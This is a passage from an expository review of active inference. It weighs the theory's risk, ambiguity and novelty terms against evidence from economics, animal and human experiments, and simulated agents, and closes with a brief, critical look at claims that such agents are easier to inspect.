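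Simulations in *An empirical evaluation of active inference in multi-armed bandits* (Marković, Stojić and colleagues, 2021) are consistent with this. Agents repeatedly chose among options with unknown chances of reward. Active inference was inefficient in the long run when the chances stayed fixed, but did substantially better than two leading algorithms when the best option changed from time to time. In a changing environment there is always something new to learn, and an agent has less time to benefit from a very precise estimate.

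### Is matching a distribution the right aim?

Some supporters of active inference reject expected reward as the standard for judging the forager's choice. Sajid and colleagues argue that optimal behaviour means minimising G, so maximising expected utility is optimal only in the special cases where the other terms vanish. This view is consistent, but it makes the gamble optimal by definition. The forager that takes the gamble still goes hungry on a fifth of its visits, when it could have eaten every time.

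Another defence is that an animal has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and other conditions within a range. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* describes agents as acting to keep their states distributed according to their preferences. Wei suggests reading the sharpness as a measure of how far the agent may stray from the best behaviour. However, a reward function can also represent a range, by giving every value within it the same reward. Matching adds a penalty for knowing in advance which value within the range will occur.

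Matching also doesn't deliver variety in the way one might expect. Suppose someone wants to eat at home on 80% of evenings and at a restaurant on 20%. Planning four evenings at home and one out in every five gives exactly this mix. But if each evening has its own risk, every evening's outcome is certain in advance, and the average cost is

0.8 ln(1/0.8) + 0.2 ln(1/0.2) = 0.500 nats.

Eating at home every evening has a penalty of only 0.223, and choosing by a random draw each evening has none. When the agent scores each step separately, as most programs do, matching the preferred distribution favours unpredictable choices, and planned variety scores worse than no variety.

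The best argument for valuing information apart from any particular reward comes from agents whose goals change. Kandemir and Çelikok compare their corrected active inference agent with Bayes-UCBVI, a reinforcement learning algorithm that adds a margin for error to its estimate of each action's value. Because that margin is tailored to one reward function, the algorithm can get stuck on bad actions when an adversary chooses each new goal after seeing the agent's data. The corrected agent's margin allows for errors in its whole model of the world, so it holds for every goal at once. Kandemir and Çelikok suggest that this matters for animals whose set points shift with experience and for artificial agents that set their own goals. The advantage comes from the corrected form of novelty, which the standard G lacks, and is shared by other methods that allow for errors in the whole model.

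Behaviour can be hard to use as evidence in this dispute. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* points out that exploring during a task doesn't show that someone wants anything other than reward, because exploration usually leads to more reward later. Wei mentions a theorem from statistics implying that, for any reward function and any set of choices, some prior beliefs would make those choices optimal. The choice between a certain meal and an 80% chance of one avoids this problem, because an experimenter can state the odds, which leaves no unknown beliefs to explain the choice.

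## Do people weigh risk and ambiguity in this way?

Economists have long studied how people choose when they know the odds and when they don't, but they use "risk" and "ambiguity" differently from active inference. In 1921 Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where nobody can state them. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg called the lack of known odds "ambiguity" and argued that people treat it differently from risk.

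In Ellsberg's problem, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. A player wins a prize by drawing a ball of a given colour. Most people would rather bet on red from the urn with known odds than on red from the other, and the same holds for black. No estimate of what the other urn contains can justify both choices, because an urn with fewer than 50 red balls must have more than 50 black ones. Economists call this pattern ambiguity aversion.

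The urn with 50 balls of each colour has no ambiguity in the economist's sense. In active inference, it has 0.693 nats of ambiguity, the maximum for two outcomes, because even an agent that knows everything about the urn cannot predict the draw.

### Two coins

Suppose a gambler wins if a coin lands heads, and can choose between a coin known to be fair and one whose bias is unknown, with every chance of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. The gambler predicts heads with probability 0.5 for either coin, so the risk is the same for both, whatever the gambler's preferences. With a preference of 0.8 for winning, the risk is 0.223 nats.

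The unknown coin also offers information about its bias. If the gambler knew the bias, the entropy of a flip would be 0.5 nats on average, compared with 0.693 for a flip of the fair coin. The difference of 0.193 nats is what one flip is expected to reveal. It appears in the ambiguity if the modeller treats the bias as a hidden state, and in the novelty if the modeller treats it as a parameter:

| In nats | Fair coin | Unknown coin, bias as a hidden state | Unknown coin, bias as a parameter |
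|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| Novelty (subtracted) | 0 | 0 | 0.193 |
| G | 0.916 | 0.723 | 0.723 |

The agent prefers the unknown coin under either description, picking it 55% of the time at a choice precision of 1 and 87% at a choice precision of 10. In the middle column, the coin that an economist would call ambiguous has the lower ambiguity as active inference defines it.

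The agent would also give up some chance of winning to get this information. With a preference of 0.8 for winning, it would choose the unknown coin over one known to land heads 63% of the time. With a preference of 0.99, it would choose the unknown coin only if the known coin landed heads less than about 54% of the time.

### What could reconcile people with the theory

If the gambler can flip the same coin many times and bet on either side, the unknown coin is the better choice even for someone who cares only about winning. After one flip of the unknown coin, the chance that the next flip lands on the same side is 2/3. Over ten flips, a gambler who always bets on the side that has come up more often wins 6.8 times on average, compared to 5 for the fair coin.

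A gambler who flips only once can't use what they learn, so someone who maximises expected reward would be indifferent between the coins. An agent that minimises G would still prefer the unknown one. Ellsberg's problem describes a single bet, and most people choose the known odds instead. A modeller could set the credit for information to zero for bets that won't be repeated, but this would explain only indifference, not why people avoid the unknown odds.

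Suspicion could explain the avoidance. A player may fear that whoever filled the urn put in few balls of the winning colour. To cancel a credit of 0.193 nats, this fear would have to lower the player's expected chance of winning by about 14 percentage points at a preference of 0.8, or by 4 points at 0.99. Letting players name the winning colour after the urn is filled should remove most grounds for suspicion.

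Sharper preferences for winning cannot reverse the choice, because the agent predicts the same outcomes for both coins. A modeller could instead give novelty a negative weight, which would describe ambiguity aversion but abandon the theory's fixed weighting of information against reward.

In 2019 Schwartenbeck, Passecker and colleagues published *Computational mechanisms of curiosity and goal-directed exploration*, which defends the way G scores options. They argue that an agent should dislike an option it knows to pay off half the time, which they call "certain ambiguity". If the agent is unsure whether the chance is one half, the same option becomes attractive because the agent can learn from it. People in Ellsberg's problem have the opposite preference. Yaniv Abir and colleagues, who study how people explore a simulated environment, write that people often avoid uncertainty even though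 the purpose of exploration is to reduce it.

### Curiosity with and without a use

The paper by Schwartenbeck and colleagues is about simulated agents, but it describes what to look for in real ones. In its main example, a rat chooses between a maze arm that always holds a small reward and another that holds either a large reward or nothing. The rat doesn't know the odds in the uncertain arm. When the large reward was there half the time, the simulated rat tried the uncertain arm for about ten trials and then settled on the safe one. When the chance was 75%, it stayed with the uncertain arm. A version with high choice precision and no credit for novelty never discovered that the uncertain arm was better.

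Across 1,000 simulated experiments, curious agents strongly preferred the uncertain arm at first, and this preference faded as they learned the odds. Agents that explored only by choosing at random showed no early preference. Researchers can therefore distinguish curiosity from randomness in people by looking at the first few trials. Later trials are harder to interpret, because people choose rewarding options more often and so know more about them. But a person who only wanted to maximise reward would also have reason to prefer the uncertain arm early on, if many trials remained.

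Better evidence that information matters for its own sake comes from experiments in which it has no use. An animal chooses between two options and then waits for its reward. With one option, a signal during the wait reveals how large the reward will be, but the animal cannot act on this information. In studies that Schwartenbeck and colleagues review, pigeons preferred this option when it gave two pellets on average and the other always gave three. Starlings, rats, monkeys and people also gave up some reward to learn the outcome early. G can explain these choices, which expected reward alone cannot. Schwartenbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the signal might instead make waiting more pleasant, because the animal can look forward to the reward.

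One finding conflicts with the simplest version of G. In a 2015 experiment by Blanchard and colleagues, monkeys preferred the informative option more strongly when both options offered more water. G adds the value of information to the value of reward, so the amount of water should not affect this preference. Schwartenbeck and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulation only after they let choice precision rise from 0.5 to 2 as the rewards grew. The theory allows choice precision to change, but they chose this change to match behaviour that was already known.

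### Paying a ranger for information

*The Neural Correlates of Novelty and Variability in Human Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 25 people, with an average age of about 21, collected apples in an imaginary forest. They made 120 choices between two paths, and their pay depended on how many apples they collected. The left path always gave 6 apples. The right path gave between 0 and 12, depending on which of two contexts applied. The context changed at random on each trial. On some trials, participants could give a ranger one apple to find out the context. They had to learn for themselves what the right path gave in each context.

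Participants usually asked the ranger. When they learned the context was good, they almost always took the right-hand path. In the poor context, they tended to try the right-hand path at first and then switch to the left, though they still tried the right now and then in later trials. When they did not know the context, they chose between the paths more or less at random.

A reward maximiser who knew the payoffs would also ask the ranger. The right path gives an average of 9.6 apples in the good context and 2.4 in the poor one, so without the ranger both paths average 6. Someone who asks can take the right path in the good context and the left path in the poor one, for an average of 7.8 apples, or 6.8 after paying the ranger. Asking therefore gains 0.8 apples per trial, so the participants' preference for it does not show that they valued information for its own sake. Their early choices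 of the right path in the poor context are better evidence of curiosity, because those choices could teach them how bad that context was.

Zhang and colleagues fitted three models to each person's choices. One chose by G, and the other two learned from rewards. One of these only updated the values of the options from their outcomes, while the other also learned a model of the task. The researchers compared the models using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a model for each number fitted to the data. The model that chose by G had the best score, even though it had five fitted numbers and the others had two and three. When the researchers generated artificial choices from each model, the model that had produced the choices scored best.

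Neither rival model gave any credit for information, so the result supports including such a credit, but it cannot distinguish G from a reward learner with an exploration bonus. It also cannot test whether people weigh risk and ambiguity equally, because the fitted version of G had separate weights for novelty, information about the context, and reward, and these weights could differ from person to person.

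One of the paper's reviewers raised similar doubts. The first version compared G with a single reward learner that the paper didn't describe, and its measure of fit did not penalise extra parameters. The reviewer could not see how beating such a model was strong evidence for active inference, and wrote that the paper's central claim, that active inference describes real decisions well, "remains unvalidated". Zhang and colleagues added the second reward learner and the penalty. They conceded that one could design a reward learner that explores similarly, and said they aimed to show that active inference is consistent with human choices.

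The reviewer also asked to see the model's predictions next to what people did. Zhang and colleagues at first replied that this was impossible because the simulated task differed slightly from the real one, but they later added a trial-by-trial comparison. The match was good overall, but the model did not predict people's late visits to the right path in the poor context. Zhang and colleagues suggest these visits may happen because people forget what they have learned and check again.

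### What the brain recordings add

Zhang and colleagues also recorded participants' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp, a method called electroencephalography (EEG), and estimated which brain regions the signals came from. They tested whether the activity varied from trial to trial with the quantities in the fitted model. While people decided whether to ask the ranger, G correlated with activity in the frontal pole, at the very front of the brain. While they chose a path, G correlated with activity in the middle frontal gyrus, a nearby region.

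Expected reward predicted the same activity almost as well. In one part of the middle frontal gyrus, the average t-value, which measures how clearly a correlation stands out from noise, was −4.82 for G and 4.65 for the reward term alone. The signs differ because good options have a low G and a high reward. Zhang and colleagues interpret the stronger correlation to mean that G better represents the value guiding people's actions, but a difference this small is weak evidence. They also found no region whose activity reliably tracked how uncertain people were, as distinct from how much reducing the uncertainty was worth.

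The locations are uncertain too. The researchers initially tested many brain regions at many moments without correcting for it, which makes some false positives likely. After the reviewer objected, they added a correction, and some of the regions changed. They described these results as "somewhat unstable". Another reviewer pointed out that their filter removed signals slower than one cycle per second, including any activity that builds up gradually as people learn.

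An earlier version of the paper was called *The Neural Correlates of Ambiguity and Risk in Human Decision-Making*. It used "ambiguity" for uncertainty that people can reduce by trying an option and "risk" for variation that remains however often they try it, which is closer to economists' usage than to the two terms of G. After a referee pointed out the clash, the researchers replaced the words with "novelty" and "variability". The new terms can still mislead, because *The Neural Correlates of Novelty and Variability in Human Decision-Making* defines variability as uncertainty inherent in the environment, yet its "value of reducing variability" is the value of learning the context, which the ranger can reveal for one apple.

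### Old data from the two-step task

A larger comparison comes from Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*. They reanalysed the choices of 278 people in four earlier datasets. In the two-step task, a person first chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to one of two further choices but sometimes leads to the other. The second choice gives a reward or not, with odds that slowly drift. (In one dataset, the outcome was a future electric shock or its absence, either for the participant or for somebody else.)

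The rival model was a standard one for this task. It combines simple learning from rewards with planning that uses knowledge of the task, but has no credit for information. Gijsen and colleagues estimated the share of people whose choices active inference described better, using two criteria that penalise fitted numbers to different degrees:

| Dataset | People | Share under the lighter penalty (AIC) | Share under the heavier penalty (BIC) |
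|---|---|---|---|
| Magic Carpet | 24 | 86% | 82% |
| Spaceship | 21 | 89% | 87% |
| Online | 197 | 43% | 68% |
| Shock (two conditions) | 36 | 50% and 41% | 66% and 65% |

Active inference clearly performed best in the two smallest datasets, which had 45 people in total. In the others, the result depended on the criterion. People in the Magic Carpet and Spaceship experiments received especially thorough and intuitive instructions, and they planned more.

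The active inference model's advantage may come from how it learns. It kept a full probability distribution for each option's odds, while the rival kept a single estimate, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the learning rule from the effect of the credit for information. In the two datasets that favoured active inference, its advantage correlated with how much people planned (0.71 and 0.63), and less strongly with how much weight they gave to information.

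Gijsen and colleagues also estimated how sharp each person's preferences were, and the estimates fell into two clusters. About half of the participants had preferences flat enough for information to affect their choices, and most of the others behaved almost as if only reward mattered. The participants influenced by information did not earn more than the others, who earned 11.9% more in the Magic Carpet dataset.

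Even for the most curious participants, the model only partly reproduced how they explored. Some people in these experiments had described visiting one of the second choices several times and then deliberately switching to the other, but the model's simulated choices showed this pattern only faintly. So the study supports an effect of information in some people, but not the form that G's formula gives it.

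### Anticipating when the odds will change

In *Revealing human sensitivity to a latent temporal structure of changes* (2022), Marković, Reiter and Kiebel gave 74 people a choice between two cards, one of which won 80% of the time and the other 20%. The cards sometimes swapped odds without warning. The swaps came at fairly regular intervals for 41 people and at random for the other 33, with an average of about 19 trials between swaps in both groups. Fifty of the 74 could also skip a bet to find out which card was currently better.

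Forty-five of those 50 players used this option at least once, and those who used it more chose the better card more often (correlation 0.6). But a reward maximiser would also use it. Each bet won or lost 10 euro cents, so a player who had no idea which card was better would gain nothing on average by betting. Looking instead of betting therefore cost nothing on average, and afterwards each bet was worth an average of 6 cents until the next swap.

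Marković and colleagues modelled the players as agents that minimise G and learn how regular the swaps are. They estimated that 11 of the 41 people in the regular group expected some regularity, compared with 1 of the 33 in the irregular group. As the model predicted, over time these 11 chose the better card more often and looked less, because they could anticipate the swaps.

This is good evidence that some people learn the timing of changes, but it doesn't favor G over expected reward, because the study compared versions of the same agent with different beliefs about timing. The agent also had an adjustable preference for seeing the informative cue, on top of the credit for information that G already contains. The model fit people who never looked by giving them a preference for losing over seeing the cue. Adjusting this preference lets the model fit both players who look often and players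 who never do.

### Drivers in an emergency

Schumann, Engström and colleagues at Delft University of Technology and the self-driving car company Waymo applied G to decisions that people make in seconds. Their 2026 paper, *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, describes a simulated driver that predicts how other cars might move and chooses the plan with the lowest G. The driver prefers to keep its speed, stay in its lane, avoid harsh braking and steering, keep a safe distance and, above all, avoid collisions. When another car does something unexpected, evidence against the current plan builds up until the driver makes a new one.

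The researchers compared the model with human data from three kinds of emergency. In one, the car ahead brakes suddenly, and in another, an oncoming car crosses into the driver's lane. They adjusted the model's parameters by hand until it reproduced human behaviour in both cases. They then tested it, with the same parameters, on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path without giving way. The model closely reproduced when people reacted and whether they braked or swerved. The third case is the most convincing, because they hadn't fitted the model to it.

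However, this success does little to show whether drivers count ambiguity. Schumann and colleagues expected reward-like preferences, not information, to determine what the driver does in these emergencies, because a driver has little chance to learn anything useful before the cars meet. In the model, the evidence that triggers a new plan also depends only on the driver's preferences. A driver approaching a blind corner, who can slow down or move over to see more, would be a better test. An earlier model by Engström and colleagues, on which this one builds, deals with such situations.

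## Do artificial agents act better when they count ambiguity?

Engineers can remove the ambiguity term from an agent and see whether it does worse, a test that psychologists cannot run. In one maze, where fog covers part of the shortest route, the agent does worse without the term. In several other studies, the agent's sensors are equally reliable everywhere, so ambiguity adds the same amount to every plan's score and cannot affect which plan the agent chooses. Those agents succeed because of novelty or good planning.

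### A maze with fog

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* describes a grid maze with two routes to the goal. The direct route takes four steps, but it crosses a square where the agent can drift off course and a block of fog where it can barely tell squares apart. The other route takes eight steps along the top row, where the agent can recognise every square. An agent that gets lost in the fog wastes moves bumping into walls.

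When the agents knew the maze and their own sensors from the start, the one that minimised G took the long route in all 30 runs. An agent that counted only its preference for the goal went through the fog and succeeded in 18 of 30. Novelty can't explain the difference, because the agents had nothing left to learn about their models. The agent that minimised G also had a term for how unpredictable its movements were, but removing that term made almost no difference in a version of the maze where the agent had to learn its sensors, so ambiguity is the remaining explanation.

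The comparison agent was weak because its planning ignored how good its sensors were. A reward maximiser that foresaw getting lost would also have reason to avoid the fog. As with the cue in the T-maze, the extra term makes up for foresight that the planner lacks.

Counting ambiguity can also stop an agent from exploring. In the version where the agents had to learn what they would see in each square, one that counted ambiguity but not novelty failed to reach the goal in any of 500 episodes. At first, it scored every unvisited square as having the maximum ambiguity, ln 25, or 3.2 nats per step, while its preference for the goal was worth only 4 nats. Crossing four unfamiliar squares would add almost 13 nats of ambiguity, so the agent stayed where it was and bumped into the wall beside its starting square.

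With novelty included, the agent went into the fog at first because all squares were equally new to it. Once it had learned that its observations there were unreliable, it took the top row to avoid ambiguity, and by then the fog was no longer new enough to draw it back. From about the thirtieth episode it reached the goal every time. The agent with preferences alone reached the goal in 81 of 100 episodes on average, because nothing it learned about its sensors could change its route.

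### Learning to control a machine from scratch

The maze has a small number of squares, and its designer listed them. In a November 2026 study, Nuijten and de Vries asked whether G also helps an agent that has to learn its whole model, including what the hidden states are.

The agent represents the hidden state as a short list of numbers. A neural network turns the present state and action into 32 features, and the predicted change in the state is a weighted sum of those features. A second network predicts the observations from the state in the same way. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the weights in the final sums and a single best estimate of everything else. Engineers call this a Bayesian last layer.

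The restriction keeps the information gain easy to compute. A distribution over all the weights of a neural network has no exact formula, but with fixed features the final step is ordinary linear regression, and Bayes' rule then gives an exact answer. The information that one step is expected to give about the weights that predict movement is

(d/2) ln(1 + u),

where d is the number of values in the state. The quantity u is the extra variance in the prediction that comes from not knowing the weights, as a multiple of the machine's own random noise. The formula has the same form as the one for the vehicle on a straight track, with u in place of V/R.

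If a state has one value and a single feature that always equals 1, u in their model is 1/(1 + n) after n observations. The gain from the first observation is ½ ln 2, or 0.35 nats. It falls to 0.05 for the tenth observation and 0.005 for the hundredth. With many features, u stays high for combinations of state and action unlike those the agent has tried, so the agent can tell where its model is weak. After one episode with a simulated pendulum, the typical gain was 0.038 nats in states the agent had visited and 0.105 in those it had not.

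Ambiguity plays no part in this because, as with the vehicle, the model gives each sensor one noise variance that applies in every state. This suits the simulated machines, whose sensors have the same small error everywhere, but the model would not represent the extra noise of a robot camera that works badly in the dark. The agent's curiosity is entirely about the weights. Most versions of G count only what observations reveal about the parameters, but this one also counts what the next hidden state reveals, because of the epistemic priors described earlier.

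### Four machines and a reward that gives no directions

Nuijten and de Vries tested the agent on four standard control problems. It had to swing a pendulum upright, rock an underpowered car up a hill, swing the tip of a two-jointed arm (the acrobot) above a line, and swing a pole upright by moving the cart under it. Each machine starts at rest at the bottom. The reward is the same everywhere except near the goal, so it doesn't guide the agent until the agent has been there.

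They compared it with established reinforcement learning methods. PETS plans with five neural networks and picks the action sequence with the highest predicted reward. They also ran PETS with a bonus for actions on which the five networks disagree, using the best bonus weight for each machine. MBPO trains a control rule on short simulated runs of a learned model, and SAC learns a control rule from real experience alone. A further rival was their own agent without the information terms. Every method had ten episodes of 300 to 500 steps, in ten separate runs. The table gives the average share of steps at the goal in the tenth episode:

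| Machine | Full agent | Same agent without information terms | PETS with bonus | Best of PETS, MBPO and SAC | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 75% | 0% | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| Mountain car | 38% | 0% | 33% | 21% | 32% |
| Acrobot | 21% | 0% | 13% | 3% | 3% |
| Cart-pole | 89% | 89% | 42% | 42% | 5% |

Without the information terms, the agent never reached the goal in its tenth episode on three of the machines, although random actions sometimes did. It plans 40 steps ahead. If none of its simulated runs reaches the goal, they all look equally good, so it stays near the start. On the acrobot it visited 0.2% of the possible states, compared with 17% for the full agent. On the mountain car it reached the goal in five of ten runs during the first episode, while its model was still random, and never after the second episode.

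The cart-pole is different because random actions swing the light pole through the upright position in half of all episodes. The agent finds the goal by accident, so it doesn't need the information terms. It also succeeded without them in all ten runs on both the pendulum and the cart-pole when the researchers used a reward that rises steadily towards the goal. On the cart-pole, the agent beat PETS with or without the information terms, so some of its lead over PETS comes from a better model or planner.

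The mountain car scores need careful reading because even random actions score 32%. Once the simulated car passes the top of the hill, it rolls to the edge of the track and stays there, which counts as being at the goal. The full agent reached the goal in all ten runs but scored little more than random actions, because it tried to stop on the slope just below the top.

Nuijten and de Vries planned to count successful runs, but after seeing the results they switched to the share of steps, because random actions met their criterion for the acrobot in most episodes. By the original count, the full agent succeeded in all ten runs on every machine. The conclusions are nearly the same, except that the full agent's lead on the acrobot over PETS with the bonus is no longer statistically significant.

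The agent used one preference scale for all four machines, while the best bonus weight for PETS ranged from 10 on the pendulum to zero on the cart-pole. Seeking information also didn't distract the agent from the task in the long run. By the tenth episode on the pendulum, the information terms added only about 0.03 nats per step. In runs of 100 episodes, the agent kept the pendulum upright for 82% of the steps in the last ten episodes.

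The method has weaknesses that would matter more on larger problems. The agent counts the same information again at every step it plans to spend in an unfamiliar region, much as the T-maze agent counts the cue's information twice when it scores a fixed plan to stay at the cue. Information gain also grows with the number of sensors and state values, while the reward does not, so Nuijten and de Vries expect the right preference scale to change. When they put walls close to the cart on its track, no method succeeded in any of six runs. Their own model is smooth and has equal noise everywhere, so it could not represent the cart hitting a wall.

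Curiosity also helps when an agent must find the right rule from a list. In *Active inference and artificial reasoning*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2025) gave an agent three coloured balls to look at one at a time, and 81 possible rules for which colour to name. Under the true rule, the colour of the centre ball determines which ball's colour to name. An agent that valued information about the rules and the model's parameters found the rule after 19.4 trials on average, compared with 28.5 for one that valued only information about the balls' colours. The researchers gave the agent no preferences about being right or wrong until it had settled on a rule, so it never had to weigh information against reward.

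### Why earlier agents left the information out

The first active inference agents to use neural networks seldom used all of G. *Scaling active inference* (Tschantz, Baltieri and colleagues, 2019) gives a formula with credit for information about both states and parameters, but drops the credit for states because its agents could see the state directly. It also tests curiosity and reward separately. On the mountain car, an agent that sought information covered more of the possible positions and speeds than one that sought reward, with or without random noise in its actions.

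Tschantz and colleagues removed the information terms completely on two tasks with more helpful rewards, balancing a pendulum and making a simulated robot hop. The agent learned both in fewer than 100 rounds of training, about a tenth as many as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm needed. That result is good evidence for planning with a learned model but no evidence for G, because only the reward part of G remained.

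Other groups simplified G or did not use it. In their review, Nuijten and de Vries describe agents that trained a network on the free energy of past observations and never planned with G. Other agents learned to estimate G with one network and to act with another. One group gave its agent a picture of the goal and left out information gain.

A badly estimated information term can make an agent perform worse. *Deconstructing deep active inference*, a 2023 paper by Champion, Grześ and two colleagues, compared agents on a task that involved moving a shape around an image. The agents that maximised reward solved the task, but an agent that minimised G kept moving the shape down.

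Its program estimated information gain by comparing two networks, one that predicted the next state and one that inferred the state from the next image. The estimate in effect favoured actions for which the two networks agreed. The agent could make them agree by repeating one action until it predicted the result well, so it stopped exploring, even though the term was meant to make it explore. The researchers left open how to write the information term for such agents. A Bayesian last layer avoids this particular failure because it computes the information about the weights from a formula instead of estimating it from the disagreement of two networks.

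### Two food sources

The agents so far had a goal to reach, but those in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (September 2026) only have to stay alive. The paper compares active inference with the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent has no preferred outcomes and tries to keep as many different courses of action open as it can. Such an agent avoids starving because death would leave it with no actions to choose from.

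The agents live on a 5 × 5 grid with a food source in each of two opposite corners. Each agent can store up to 30 units of energy and uses one per step. Finding food restores 15. At each step, a full source has an 80% chance of staying full, and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling. An agent learns whether a source has food only by standing on it. Anywhere else, its signal about that source is random and right half the time.

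Standing on a source therefore lowers the ambiguity by ln 2, or 0.69 nats per step. The active inference agent had equal preferences for all positions and energy levels except zero energy, which it almost never wanted. How it lived depended on its choice precision:

| Choice precision | Behaviour | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Wandered over most of the grid and usually visited both sources | 539 steps |
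| 10 | Settled at one source and spent 99.8% of its time there | 4,883 steps |

At a precision of 0.8, the active inference agent lived about as long as the maximum occupancy agent. But it stood on a food source 41% of the time, compared with 26% for the maximum occupancy agent, and travelled between the sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3. With high precision, the active inference agent survived much longer than the maximum occupancy agent, but the maximum occupancy agent was better at surviving while still roaming widely than active inference at any precision.

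The paper attributes the attraction of the food source to risk and ambiguity together, but its simulations cannot separate their effects because every active inference agent in them counted ambiguity. The risk term favours the source partly because food keeps the agent away from zero energy. The source is also the only place where the agent's next energy level is unpredictable, which lowers risk when all levels are equally preferred. When the odds of finding food are 80–20, this unpredictability gives the source an advantage of 0.50 nats per step, not much less than the 0.69 from ambiguity.

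The results also depend on a penalty for dying that the researchers set by hand. The agent's preferences gave having no energy a probability of one in a million, which implies a penalty of 13.8 nats for every step spent dead. Each future step counts for 1% less than the one before, so the total is about 1,382 nats. The researchers used 100 instead, which corresponds to a probability of 0.37, because with the consistent value the agent lived longer but hardly explored. With no penalty, agents with a precision below about 2.5 did better by their own score if they starved.

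### A household energy planner

Boik, Esterhuysen and colleagues (2025), in *EcoNet*, applied active inference to heating and electricity in a simulated one-room house. One agent sets the thermostat to heat, cool or off. The other charges or discharges a battery, and tries to limit the cost of electricity and the resulting greenhouse gas emissions. Every two hours, each agent scores all 729 plans for the next 12 hours by risk plus ambiguity.

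The agents in the main simulation faced no uncertainty, because they had an accurate model of the house, the weather and the prices, and they observed the state exactly. Ambiguity was therefore zero for every plan, and the agents ranked plans by risk alone. In another simulation, the thermostat agent had to learn how the house warms and cools, and by day 40 it controlled the temperature as well as an agent that knew this from the start. Its sensors were still exact, so ambiguity was again zero. The formula that Boik and colleagues give for G also has no novelty term, so plans get no direct credit for helping the agent learn about the house.

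The planner behaved sensibly. The room's deviations from its target temperature added up to 22 degrees a day, compared with 64 in a house with no heating or cooling, even though the researchers had deliberately made the heating system too weak. The battery agent charged when electricity was cheap and discharged when it was expensive. When the researchers lengthened the expensive evening period, an agent that planned 12 hours ahead charged the battery in time, but one that planned eight hours ahead started too late.

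But any good planner with the same preferences and the same exact model might have done as well, and Boik and colleagues did not run one for comparison. They describe an earlier active inference system for buildings that kept rooms closer to the desired temperature than reinforcement learning did, but say this may not be surprising, since the system started with knowledge of the heating equipment. Ambiguity could matter in a real house, where thermometers are unreliable and nobody knows when the family will be home. Boik and colleagues suggest that a later version could ask the householder whether a room will be in use that evening. This would be a good test of the information terms, because asking is a slight inconvenience and the answer is useful only if it changes the heating.

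### Are these agents easier to audit?

Some researchers value active inference agents more because they can be inspected than because they perform well. Philip Wilson and colleagues, including Friston, make this case in *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026). Phenotyping is a term from computational psychiatry, where researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's behaviour and look for the parameters that explain it. Wilson and colleagues propose doing the same for AI systems, whether or not they use active inference.

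Some researchers argue that an inspector can trace an active inference agent's actions back to their causes, because the agent stores its beliefs, preferences and predictions as separate probability distributions. The inspector can read each one and see how they combined to give each plan its score. If the agent does something strange, the fault must lie in its beliefs, its preferences or the assumptions of its model, because it always chooses the plan with the lowest score, G.

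The paper supports this with a worked example, a T-maze with three actions and four possible observations. The researchers measure the agent's empowerment, which is how much control its actions give it over what it observes next. At the start, empowerment is 1 bit, because going left and going right lead to the same prediction, an even chance of cheese or a shock. Once the agent has entered an arm and is stuck there, empowerment is zero. After the agent reads the cue, all three actions have different predicted results, and empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

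An inspector can therefore calculate from the agent's model how much control it expects to have. The researchers did not test whether an inspector can explain or predict behaviour. They set the agent's beliefs by hand to the true ones, so there was no mistaken belief to find. They also did not ask anyone to diagnose a misbehaving agent or compare this with inspecting another type of agent. The measure also depends on how the modeller describes the maze. In the standard software version, which has 24 possible observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has read the cue.

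The paper then argues that as an agent's empowerment grows, physical restrictions become less effective and people should control it by shaping its preferences instead. The example includes no attempt to control the agent by either method.

The claim about inspection assumes that a person can understand the agent's hidden states. This holds for the T-maze, where the modeller named the states, but not for the pendulum swing-up agent, which learned its own states as lists of numbers. An inspector could read that agent's preferences, which were about a known reward, but not its beliefs.

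An agent's preferences are also not enough to predict what it will do. In Kouw's cue grid, the agent that never checked the cue had preferences that look reasonable, with almost all the probability on a reward. In the food simulations, an inspector who read only the preference distribution would conclude that the agent considered starving a million-to-one outcome, but the cost built into its planning implied a preference of 0.37. The researchers could calculate this second figure only because both numbers were explicit. That is an advantage over a network whose goals aren't stored in any particular place, but an inspector still has to do the calculation.

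Phenotyping a system that is not an active inference agent is harder still, because it has no stored beliefs or preferences to read and the inspector has to guess them from its behaviour. By the theorem Wei mentions, choices alone can't reveal what such a system prefers, so the inspector also needs evidence of what it believes.
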